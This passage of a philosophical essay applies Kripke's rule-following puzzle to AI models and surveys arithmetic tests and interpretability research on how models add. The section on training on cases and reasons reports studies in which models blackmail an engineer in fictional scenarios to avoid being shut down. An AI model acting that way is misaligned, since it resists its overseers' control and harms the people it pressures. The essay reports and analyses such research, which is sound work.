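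But she agrees with Stroud that regular behaviour is not enough for meaning. Suppose engineers programmed two automata to play the builders' game, one to emit "Slab" wherever a wall needed a slab and the other to fetch one. Ginsborg finds it intuitively implausible that the word would mean anything to the automata. She proposes that a speaker must also take her responses to be appropriate, in a primitive sense that does not require her to have grasped a rule first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may not exclude quus-like readings, since a pattern of responses that someone takes to be appropriate can still fit more than one of them. Her condition is also hard to check in a machine, because even if the invoice system added "and 600 is the right answer" to its report, a programmer could make the automata produce similar statements.

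### Customs and triangles

Primitivists who give up on explaining meaning can still say what it requires, and some think it requires other people. Miller, drawing on McDowell, holds that a person can apply a rule without interpreting it because other people have trained her into a custom of following such rules. For example, a child learns to add from people who already add. They show her how, point out her mistakes and eventually trust her to add on her own.

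AI developers also speak of training, but the resemblance is partly verbal. While a network is learning to predict text, nobody shows it anything or tells it that it has gone wrong. Later stages, in which people compare and rate a model's answers, are more like teaching. It is hard to say whether they are similar enough, because Miller describes training and custom in terms that already involve meaning, and thinks that philosophy cannot explain them further. In his sense, training someone into a custom means bringing them to understand it. So we would need to know whether the invoice system understands before we could tell whether its training was of this kind.

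Child notes a similar circularity in Wittgenstein's story of the chimpanzees. If we are unsure whether the chimpanzees are following rules or merely acting in a regular way, we will be equally unsure whether they are treating any attempt as a mistake, so the story cannot settle a doubtful case.

Wittgenstein also mentions a condition that outsiders can check. A community has a practice of multiplying only if one can predict that people who have learned it will nearly always answer "625" when asked for 25 × 25. Here "625" is just a sound or mark, so the prediction does not assume that anyone means anything. An invoice system would fail this condition if its totals for the same batch varied from day to day, but passing requires only what a pocket calculator already does.

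Verheggen sets a more specific condition, developing an argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The argument is known as triangulation because it involves two speakers and the world they share. To mean something by a word, a person must be subject to standards of correctness, and on this argument that requires being aware that they could be wrong. Verheggen holds that a person can get this awareness only by using language with someone else about things around them both. A creature that had always been alone might react to apples consistently, but it could not think that it had mistaken something for an apple.

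Verheggen contrasts this view, which she calls interpersonalist, with communitarian views, on which a person must mean by words what some community means by them to have a first language. The difference could matter if the bookkeeper and the system always used "total" for a figure that leaves out credit notes, unlike every accountant in the country. A communitarian might doubt that the system could have learned its first language from such exchanges. On Verheggen's view, it would be enough that the two had really communicated, because speakers do not have to share standards.

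Suppose the system reports 650 for a batch and the bookkeeper objects that it should be 600, because there is a credit note for 50. The system answers that the credit note is addressed to another company. She checks the document, sees that it is, and accepts 650. The two parties disagreed about an object in front of them both, and checking it settled the disagreement, so the exchange has at least the outward form of triangulation. The fact that the system receives only a scan is a weak objection, since the bookkeeper may be working from the same scan.

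It is less clear that the system is aware that it could be wrong. Language models often apologise when a user says they have made a mistake, sometimes when they have not. The system's apologies are no evidence of this awareness if it accepts every objection. If it concedes when the document contradicts it and otherwise keeps its answer, it behaves as an aware speaker would, although a defender of hypothesis N, on which the system means nothing, would predict the same behaviour.

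Copying raises a problem that does not arise with people. Under Verheggen's condition, having a language depends on having used words to communicate. A newly installed copy of the model has not communicated with anyone, though exchanges between an earlier version and its testers may have partly shaped its weights. If that history counts as the copy's own, every new copy starts with a past in which it communicated. If it doesn't, the copy could mean nothing by its words at first and something a few days later, with no change in its weights. Neither answer is contradictory, but the theory was made for speakers who cannot be copied and does not settle which is right.

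### Correction in both directions

Wittgenstein's emphasis on training suggests an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People need aligning with one another too. In his lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein discussed the order "Leave the room and don't leave the room". He suggested that we cannot obey it because nobody has trained us to respond to it, not because some logical mechanism has jammed. With the right training, people might respond by staying in their seats and letting their thoughts wander. If use and training give instructions their force, more precise instructions will never be enough to align a machine, and developers will also have to train it on how people act on such instructions, including the habits and social expectations that people rarely state.

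This is sensible advice, but it concerns performance. A calculator that divides when someone asks it to add is misaligned whether or not it can think, and repairing it aligns it without making it understand. Shared practice can help people get the right totals from the invoice system without giving them a reason to think that the system means anything.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models do not take part in the practice at all, and that people who attribute general intelligence, agency or sentience to a model, or call its errors hallucinations, all make the same category mistake. They project properties that exist only within human communication onto the machine. Fenoglio treats whether models understand as secondary to where meaning arises, and answers that it arises on the human side. On this account, only people enforce standards of correctness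 and are accountable, and a model's output has whatever standing people give it when they use it.

The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means making a commitment that others can challenge. A participant in this practice must answer challenges, can be sanctioned and bears the consequences of losing others' trust. Fenoglio describes this as a matter of position rather than behaviour, so no test result could show that a model meets the criterion. Even a model that reliably reports its own internal states would not commit itself to anything by doing so.

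However, Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could have such a position under future institutions, which makes "category mistake" a surprising name for the error. Saying that the number seven is asleep is a category mistake, and no new institution could make it true. If a change in our institutions could make a machine accountable, then calling it accountable today is more like calling someone a judge before her appointment, which is false but not a category mistake.

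Kripke's own answer to the sceptic appeals to how a community corrects its members, not to any inner fact. Discussing this answer, Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that even an ongoing practice settles only which answers count as correct, not what capacity produces them.

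A deployed model can be corrected within an ongoing practice. When the invoice system leaves out a credit note, the bookkeeper corrects it, and her correction affects its later reports for as long as it remains in the text the system receives. After that, the correction is lost unless the company stores it or the developers use it in training. But people with severe amnesia still mean things by their words, so loss of memory alone does not rule out that the system does too.

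The system also corrects the bookkeeper. If she types 4,000 for an invoice of 400, it may query the figure, and she changes it. This counts against the claim that only people enforce correctness. Fenoglio could reply that the query has an effect only because the bookkeeper accepts it, but the same is true of a junior clerk's query. The difference is that the clerk can complain to a manager if she ignores him, and may have to explain himself if he was wrong. The company could give the system some of this standing, for example by requiring staff to answer all its queries before they close the accounts. Sanctions are harder to reproduce. Developers can retrain or replace a system that makes mistakes, but it is doubtful that the system suffers a loss as a dismissed clerk does.

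So a deployed model, unlike a model under test, takes part in mutual correction, but it lacks part of the standing that a clerk has. Giving it more standing would not settle whether it understands. The same rule about queries could apply to a ten-line program that flags every amount over 1,000, and nobody would think the rule had made that program understand money.

### Being taken in

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning users' statements into questions. Some users confided in it and felt that it understood them. They did not infer this, just as the bookkeeper does not infer what her clerk means. So if people can hear understanding directly, they can apparently also think they hear it when it is absent.

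This does not refute McDowell, because a judgement can be immediate without being infallible. A birdwatcher identifies kestrels at a glance and is occasionally wrong. In discussing how we know that other people are in pain, McDowell argues that someone who sees a friend in pain has different evidence from someone who sees an actor pretending, even if they cannot tell their situations apart. The first sees that the friend is in pain, while the second sees only something that looks like it. In the same way, the bookkeeper hears what her clerk means, while ELIZA's users only seemed to hear what it meant.

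McDowell explains what the difference consists in, but his answer gives the bookkeeper no way to tell which situation she is in with the invoice system. With people she hardly needs one, because nobody has ever come across a community of fluent human speakers who meant nothing. She can reasonably trust her impression that a person understands unless something seems wrong. But some machines are known to have held conversations without understanding, and a language model's training would make it sound like us whether or not it understood. Her experience with people is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine understands.

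The birdwatcher can check her judgement by catching the bird. The nearest equivalent for understanding is to see how someone goes on. In an example of Wittgenstein's that Child develops, two people see the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and each says "Now I can go on!", but both get stuck when they try. One, Able, could have continued with 41, 55 and 71 when she spoke but has since lost the ability. The other, Unable, only thought she could. Their failures look the same, and nobody can go back and test them when they spoke.

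Engineers can retest an earlier version of the invoice system if the company kept it. Suppose the system handled credit notes well for a year, then began to leave them out after an update. Engineers could run the old version on new batches to find out whether it could deal with credit notes or had just been lucky with the ones it received. This would show whether its dispositions were like Able's or Unable's, but not whether it understood "total" or only behaved as if it did.

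A passer-by who overheard the two automata on the building site would hear someone ordering a slab. If an engineer then opened the machines and showed that each contained only a list of four sounds paired with four movements, the passer-by would probably stop thinking that one had understood the other. The passer-by did not infer the order from beliefs about machinery, but learning about the machinery could still undermine the judgement. The bookkeeper's impression that the system understands her could be corrected in the same way. Even if she hears its meaning directly, she needs other evidence to find out whether the way it produces its reports should make her doubt what she hears.

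## What tests of AI models show about how they read an instruction

Most of what researchers know about how AI models apply a general rule comes from studies of addition, which is also the skill that "report the total" requires. No study can show that a model means A rather than C, because the two never differ in a case anyone could test. But studies can rule out readings that differ from A in testable cases, and some rule out many of them.

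### Sums longer than any in training

Kripke imagined a speaker who had never added a number as large as 57. Barman and colleagues put six small language models in that position, ranging from GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, to Lucie-7B, with about 7 billion. They trained each model on additions up to a certain number of digits, then tested it on slightly longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The results for four of the models follow.

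| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Extra help raised the limit but did not remove it. Labelling each digit with its column helped most, increasing Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest numbers from 0 to 34.2 per cent.

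Barman and colleagues say that the puzzle about plus and quus predicts this collapse. That seems wrong, because Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about what anyone will answer. His argument would apply equally to a model that added correctly at every length, since its answers would still fit infinitely many quus-like functions. The results show that, beyond the trained length, these models mostly have no disposition to give the sum, so addition is a poor description of what they do there. The study doesn't identify another function that fits better, because it reports how often the answers were right and not what rule the wrong ones might fit.

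The collapse also doesn't show that the models had failed to grasp addition at shorter lengths. Jones would do badly too if she had to add two 34-digit numbers in her head. Barman and colleagues would expect someone who had the rule to get worse gradually, and a fall from 98.6 to 13.6 per cent within two digits is not gradual. But they acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, taking in a long numeral and applying the procedure to it. They also gave Llama-3.2-1B extra training on the structure of numbers. This raised how often they could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state from 12.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing, to 84.8 per cent, yet the model still failed on longer numbers.

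In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them specially. They asked for the sum of two random numbers and nothing else, a hundred times at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In many of them, a model had shifted one number a few places sideways, as if it had lined up the columns badly. In many others it had carried a 1 from a column that came to 9, or failed to carry from one that came to 10. These two kinds account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes looked largely random. Suppose a model gets each borderline column wrong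 with the same small probability p, whatever happens in the others. Then the chance that it gets through a sum with n such columns is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent and there are 15 borderline columns, this comes to about 74 per cent. The same assumption predicts where the first mistake should fall, and the prediction was close for several models.

If Smith, who answers 28 to 19 + 19, never carried, one might suspect that she meant an odd function without carrying. No such function fits Claude Opus 4.1, which usually carries correctly but sometimes fails to, with no obvious pattern. A function defined to match all its answers would be little more than a list of them, so it is much better described as adding and sometimes making mistakes. GPT-5's misplaced columns also seem to have a mundane cause. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser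 splits long numbers into groups of three digits and leaves a shorter group at the end when the digits don't divide evenly. A sceptic can still ask what makes these answers mistakes, since Bie and colleagues use addition itself as the standard.

All these models have successors, which the study does not cover. It did include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs, and that version did far better. It failed only when it miscopied the program's result or did not use the program. If the invoice system works like this, the model writes a program that does the adding. The bookkeeper's company could then check the program before the first credit note arrives. A line of code that skips negative amounts would be strong evidence of reading B.

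### Formulas and written steps

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can state a general rule and then apply it. They used 214 pairs of word problems based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. In their example, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The partner problem has the same structure but concerns a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. Each model had to solve the second problem directly. Separately, it had to write a formula for the first problem, where the correct one is (a − b − c)d, and apply its own formula to the numbers in the second.

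Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they answered directly, solving 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the problems, but the gap widened when they used their own formulas, with scores of 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. When the researchers raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent.

The formulas were about as good as before, so this was a failure of calculation rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Using those formulas, it got 181 answers right with ordinary numbers and 90 with the huge ones. When it solved the problems directly from the huge numbers and their labels, it scored 45.3 per cent, almost the same as with its formulas.

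A single formula can rule out a rival reading. A model that wrote (a − b)d for Janet's eggs, for example, would have left out the baking. If the bookkeeper asked the invoice system for a formula with a letter for the credit note, the answer would help distinguish A from B. It would not help rule out C, because the plus sign in the formula has the same quus-like readings as the word "total".

In the most revealing test, the prompt gave the model a procedure for adding two numbers, and the model had to record every step and then state the sum. At each step, it had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, and pass on the remaining digits and any new carry. For 95 + 17, the first step is to add 5 and 7, write down 2 and carry 1, which leaves 9 and 1. The second is to add 9, 1 and the carry, write 1 in front of the 2, and carry 1. No digits remain,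 so the last carry goes in front, giving 112.

Qwen3-32B gave the right sum 90 times out of 100 with five-digit numbers and 39 times with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 82 to 0. But only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote down a 0 at every step and reached a final record that gives 100,000, but then answered 96,460, which is correct.

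The sums alone would have suggested that the model followed the procedure, but the written steps rule that out. It may have found the answers some other way and made up the working. Still, it seems more likely to have interpreted the instruction correctly and failed to carry it out than to have misunderstood it. It removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps, but its carries were right only 49.4 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same one.

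These tests of formulas and procedures used openly available models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers also switched off the Qwen3 models' ability to reason at length before answering. The results show that a model can answer correctly without following the stated rule, but not how often better models do this.

### Adding on a circle

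A model may not get its answers by the steps it writes out, so interpretability researchers try to find out how it does by examining the network itself. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how one small transformer adds. They had trained it to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and giving the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

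The network does something close to turning the hand of a clock:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the school identity cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching one for sines.
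3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos w(a + b − c). This is at its highest when c is the correct answer.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. So the network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer may do well on one circle but not on all five. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

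There are only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and could test it on all the rest, where its accuracy came close to 100 per cent. If a network answers all 12,769 correctly, no quus-like function fits its answers, because any function that agrees with addition modulo 113 for every possible input is addition modulo 113.

The sceptic can still ask what the symbols stand for. If each symbol stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113, then the symbol for a + b stands for 2a + 2b, and every entry in the table is still a correct addition, but of different numbers. Any other multiplier up to 112 would also work. The complete table and the circles fit all of these interpretations equally well. The symbol "5" stands for five because the researchers intend it to, as with a calculator. The method also requires a finite list of questions,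 but there is no limit to the number of possible invoice batches.

Researchers have since disagreed about how such networks add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that very similar networks often learn another method, in which the network adds the two points as arrows instead of adding their angles. The result usually falls inside the circle, like a point on a slice of pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks that the earlier researchers had made public and found nearly identical shapes in a "Clock" network and a "Pizza" network. They conclude that the pure Clock method does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more general description that covers both methods, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is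 about recovering a number from its remainders.

Nobody in this dispute doubted that the networks add. A clerk who adds in columns and one who uses an abacus both mean addition, so doubt about the method need not lead to doubt about the function.

### How language models add

It is less clear that language models use a single method for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports something like the clock in GPT-J, an older model, and in two others. GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. Its middle layers combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and its later layers convert that helix into the answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several numbers. In its plots, the models' internal states cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster by the carry from the column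 before.

In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a less orderly process in the Llama models they mainly studied. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, a sum sets off several independent, flawed mechanisms that together push the model towards the right answer. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that the findings differ because large models' training data did not require them to learn systematic carrying. A small model trained only on multiplication, with the numbers in a suitable format, does build an explicit carry.

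If the invoice system uses a collection of rough mechanisms, the bookkeeper has a practical reason to care, because those mechanisms could agree with addition on all the usual batches and differ from it on some other ordinary input. This rival to A would differ from it in cases people can check, so tests could find the difference, and knowing the mechanisms would help engineers decide where to look.

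### Several explanations of one network

Engineers who want to read the system's meaning off its circuits also face the problem that more than one account of the circuits may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network so small that they could list the possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can calculate this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

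Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, or more than 45,000 in all. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for them. Each algorithm fitted perfectly in several places. Larger networks had more explanations, although training on several tasks at once reduced the number.

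Many of these rival explanations are harmless because a better experiment can resolve them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple network that copies its input into two parts, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either part contains a 1. Since each part is enough by itself, "P produces the output" and "Q produces the output" both pass the usual test. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets Q to 1, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if P alone produced it. The correct explanation is that each part is a backup for the other.

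Trained language models also have spare neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small models a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. He could make the models prefer "Simba" by copying in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. He did the same with other riddles and tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons each time. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. Among the riddles where copying all 12 changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

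Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models. The circuits for copying common words looked different from those for copying rare words, but each worked about as well on the other kind of word. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that an analyst can reasonably make and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. So researchers can't assume that two explanations of the same behaviour are equivalent.

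The most serious result comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). To show that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers map the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, then test the mapping by changing a state and checking that the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, on fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass as carrying out any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They also demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not work out who receives something in a sentence, yet the mapping for that task passed every test.

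This is very close to what Kripke's sceptic does with Jones. If someone can interpret her states in any way, they will fit any rule. Most interpretability researchers avoid the problem by allowing only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This is convenient, but it is also justified because a complicated mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping could be simpler the longer a model had trained. Simplicity therefore seems to track something about the network, which is more than Boghossian would grant to the naturalness of addition. But simplicity can only help to choose between algorithms that would lead to different outputs or internal states, and an adder and a machine that follows C need not differ in either in any case that could arise.

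### A proof about all numbers

Except for addition modulo 113, these tests cover only a few of infinitely many cases. One way to determine the untested cases is to assume that the function has certain symmetries. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which cites quus as an example of the problem, shows how, for some functions on lists, such assumptions can determine the results for longer lists from the results for short ones. It concedes that the sceptic could question the symmetries too.

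A proof covers all the cases at once. For example, a short proof establishes that x + y equals y + x for all numbers, which nobody could do by working through sums. Mathematicians can write such a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Bie and colleagues point out that AI systems now find proofs of new results too.

General statements can do something that examples can't. Take two statements about addition, where "next" means the following number:

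x + 0 = x, for all x
x + next(y) = next(x + y), for all x and y

Quus breaks the second statement. 56 quus 56 is 112, and the next number is 113, but 56 quus 57 is 5. The same happens to every quus-like function at the point where it departs from addition, because the two statements together fix the value of every sum. If someone accepts both statements and means them to cover all numbers, they mean addition. So a system that can reason from such statements gives better evidence that it means addition than one that has only done many sums.

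The sceptic responds by questioning the meaning of "all" instead of "+". Barman and colleagues make this point about learning a general truth by checking larger and larger ranges of cases. The method assumes that "all" keeps the same meaning as the range grows, which the sceptic disputes.

He could say that "all" has its usual meaning wherever anyone will ever apply a general statement, and a different meaning in applications too long to write out. Every line of every actual proof would stay the same. He can't say that "all" means "all up to some enormous limit", because every number has a next number by an axiom of arithmetic, and the last number below the limit would not. Another interpretation, independent of Kripke, comes from Thoralf Skolem, who showed in the 1930s that the standard axioms of arithmetic are also true of number systems with extra members, larger than all the ordinary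 numbers. Proofs from those axioms hold in these systems too, so the proofs cannot establish that "all numbers" covers only the ordinary ones.

Even if we set the sceptic aside, approval by the proof checker Lean is not by itself good evidence of understanding. Lean checks the form of each step, so it would accept the same lines from a random number generator, and nobody thinks Lean itself understands numbers. Finding a proof is much better evidence, provided the proof was not in the system's training data, because it is hard to see how a system could find a long new proof by matching new cases to old ones.

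Even so, a system can be good at general reasoning and bad at applying a rule. Bie and colleagues were surprised that models which had helped with research in mathematics could not reliably add long numbers. Barman and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B exactly how to check whether all the numbers in a list are positive. The instructions improved its accuracy on shorter lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. People can be good at reasoning and misapply a rule too. The great mathematician Alexander Grothendieck is said to have offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19, and people don't take this as evidence that he didn't know what a prime was.

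### Training on cases and training on reasons

Instructions about conduct are harder to test than arithmetic, because there is no table of correct answers. But developers can teach a model to behave well in the same ways someone can teach addition, either by showing it many cases alone or by explaining the principle as well.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models with fictional scenarios that tempt them to do something wrong in pursuit of a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they started from, gave in 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

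In a third set of training data, the users faced the ethical dilemmas rather than the assistant. They asked for advice, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. This training worked as well as the best training on temptations while using a small fraction of the data, and the resulting model did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate went back up to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles.

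A model trained only on example cases might have learned to behave well in general, or only to refuse in scenarios that resemble those cases. These two possibilities differ in accessible cases, as A and B do, so a different kind of scenario can distinguish them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. This is evidence against reading its good score as a sign that it had learned to behave well in general.

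The models trained with reasons may not have grasped the principle. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the reasons, since the better responses also came from different prompts and may have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on the role it was playing. Training on reasons may have strengthened that role without teaching a principle.

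Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. But they warn that a model might memorise the principles without internalising them. Llama-3.1-70B made mistakes on long lists even though it had been given the rule for checking them, and a model could likewise recite a principle about honesty that did not determine its behaviour.

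### What a reductionist and a primitivist would make of the results

Someone who thinks that meaning consists in dispositions can treat the addition tests as measurements of meaning. On Jared Warren's proposal, to mean addition is to have a stable tendency to give the sum when clear-headed. Lucie-7B had such a tendency for numbers of up to 30 digits but had lost it by 34. Warren could say that the model does not mean addition, or that it is not clear-headed when adding long numbers, as he presumably would say of Jones adding thousand-digit numbers. To excuse Jones's failures at a thousand digits but not Lucie-7B's at 34, he needs a reason other than that Jones means addition and Lucie-7B doesn't.

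A reductionist who looks to internal structure instead has to answer Sutter and colleagues. If meaning addition consists in carrying out a certain algorithm, and any network carries out any algorithm under some mapping, then every network means addition and every other operation as well. Restricting the mappings avoids this, but the restriction becomes part of the theory of meaning and needs a defence. The reductionist could use the finding about training in that defence. The many circuits that Méloux and colleagues found are a smaller problem, as long as they all compute the same function.

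Neither problem troubles a primitivist, who doesn't think meaning consists in a tendency or a circuit. Lucie-7B might mean addition and still fail at 31 digits, as Smith means addition but forgets to carry. But a primitivist could say this about any system, whatever its results, and then the results wouldn't be evidence of what the system means. To use them as evidence, the primitivist needs laws that connect meaning with behaviour or structure, and would have to decide which failures and mappings count, just as the reductionist does.

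The reductionist and the primitivist could agree about most of what the bookkeeper wants to know. Suppose the invoice system reports 600 for the batch with the credit note, writes a formula that subtracts it, and changes its total as expected when engineers alter the internal state that represents the amount. Both would rule out B. They might even agree about C. Someone who defined a quus-like function and set out to follow it would probably have some trace of the extra clause in their thinking, so engineers could look for such a trace in the system. If they found none, a reductionist who ties meaning to structure would have some evidence against C, and so would a primitivist who accepts a law linking meaning to structure. Kripke's sceptic would reply that a clause which never applies need not leave a trace.

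On hypothesis N, the system behaves and works in exactly this way but means nothing. Some reductionists would call N a contradiction, because they hold that a system with those dispositions and that structure thereby means A. For a primitivist, N remains possible, and none of these experiments changes its probability relative to A.

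## Whether conforming to an instruction is enough without grasping it

Conforming to an instruction means only producing the required result, while grasping it means acting from an understanding of it. If meaning facts are primitive, the bookkeeper may be able to establish that the invoice system conforms to "report the total of each day's invoices", but never that it grasps the instruction. How much this matters to her depends on which rival hypothesis she can't rule out.

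Reading C does her no harm, because no system will ever reach a case where it differs from A. A reading that differs from A in cases just beyond the limits of the company's present computer is more worrying, because a larger computer could reach those cases. But she can test for the difference after the upgrade.

Reading B, which leaves out credit notes, could cost her money. Until she tests it, this is an ordinary doubt about untested cases, which every theory of meaning faces. A philosopher who thinks meaning consists in dispositions still has to infer the system's dispositions from a sample. A system that got six batches in a thousand wrong would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 500 random batches right, so 500 correct totals are good evidence that the error rate is below 0.6 per cent. At one batch every working day, that still allows one or two wrong totals a year, and the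 estimate applies only if next year's batches resemble the ones the clerk checked.

Under hypothesis N, the system conforms to the instruction in every case but grasps nothing. Primitivism makes this possibility very hard to rule out. The lack of grasp has, by definition, no effect on the totals, so if it matters, it must matter for some other reason.

### Ersatz meaning

People already learn a good deal from text that may have no meaning of its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless, explain this with the example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to resemble the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita sees the trail and automatically reads it as a sentence about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whichever comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker produced it, though she would agree,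 if asked, that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that a reader attributes through such pretence "ersatz meaning."

They think that people read chatbots in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. The user assumes that it is the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. She is trying to choose the reading that is most likely to teach her something, not to discover what the output means.

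The pretence can't fully explain how Sita learns, because she could adopt it just as easily with the ant's trail. She could read the trail, go to the window and find nothing there. The chatbot is more useful because its answers, read in the natural way, are true much more often than an ant's trails would be.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already proposed a similar view and compared chatbots to instruments. A listener who is told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot to learn where a real town is. Similarly, a person using a pocket calculator treats the marks on its display as answers to questions, and gains knowledge because the marks reliably match the correct sums. Mallory adds that the same calculator could support a game in which it computes quus, and that asking which function it is really computing is meaningless.

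Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think no pretence is necessary. If a speaker intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, she has said something false about rats, even though she never intended to use that word. They conclude that words, including a chatbot's, have their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker intends. But they set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by its words, so their view is compatible with N. Whichever account is right, the bookkeeper can read "600" in the system's report as she would read it in a clerk's, and rely on it as far as the system's track record justifies.

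### Pretending that someone is listening

An instruction doesn't need an ersatz meaning, because the bookkeeper already means something by it. She does have to pretend that someone at the other end understands her. This pretence is useful because she can choose her words as she would for a clerk, and developers have trained the system to respond to such words much as a clerk would. It even deals with C, since in Mallory's kind of game she is asking for a sum, so the sum is the right answer.

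If one reading of a chatbot's sentence makes it absurd, the reader can choose another. Someone giving a system an instruction lacks this freedom, because once the system has acted, reinterpretation won't undo what it did.

The pretence can also lead the bookkeeper to leave things out. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who prepared for a dinner party by telling her three young sons not to go in the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She didn't think to forbid eating the daisies on the dining table, and the boys ate them. Most adults would not need that rule. If the bookkeeper talks to the system as though it were an adult, she will leave out whatever adults don't need to hear, and only testing can show whether the system needs to hear it.

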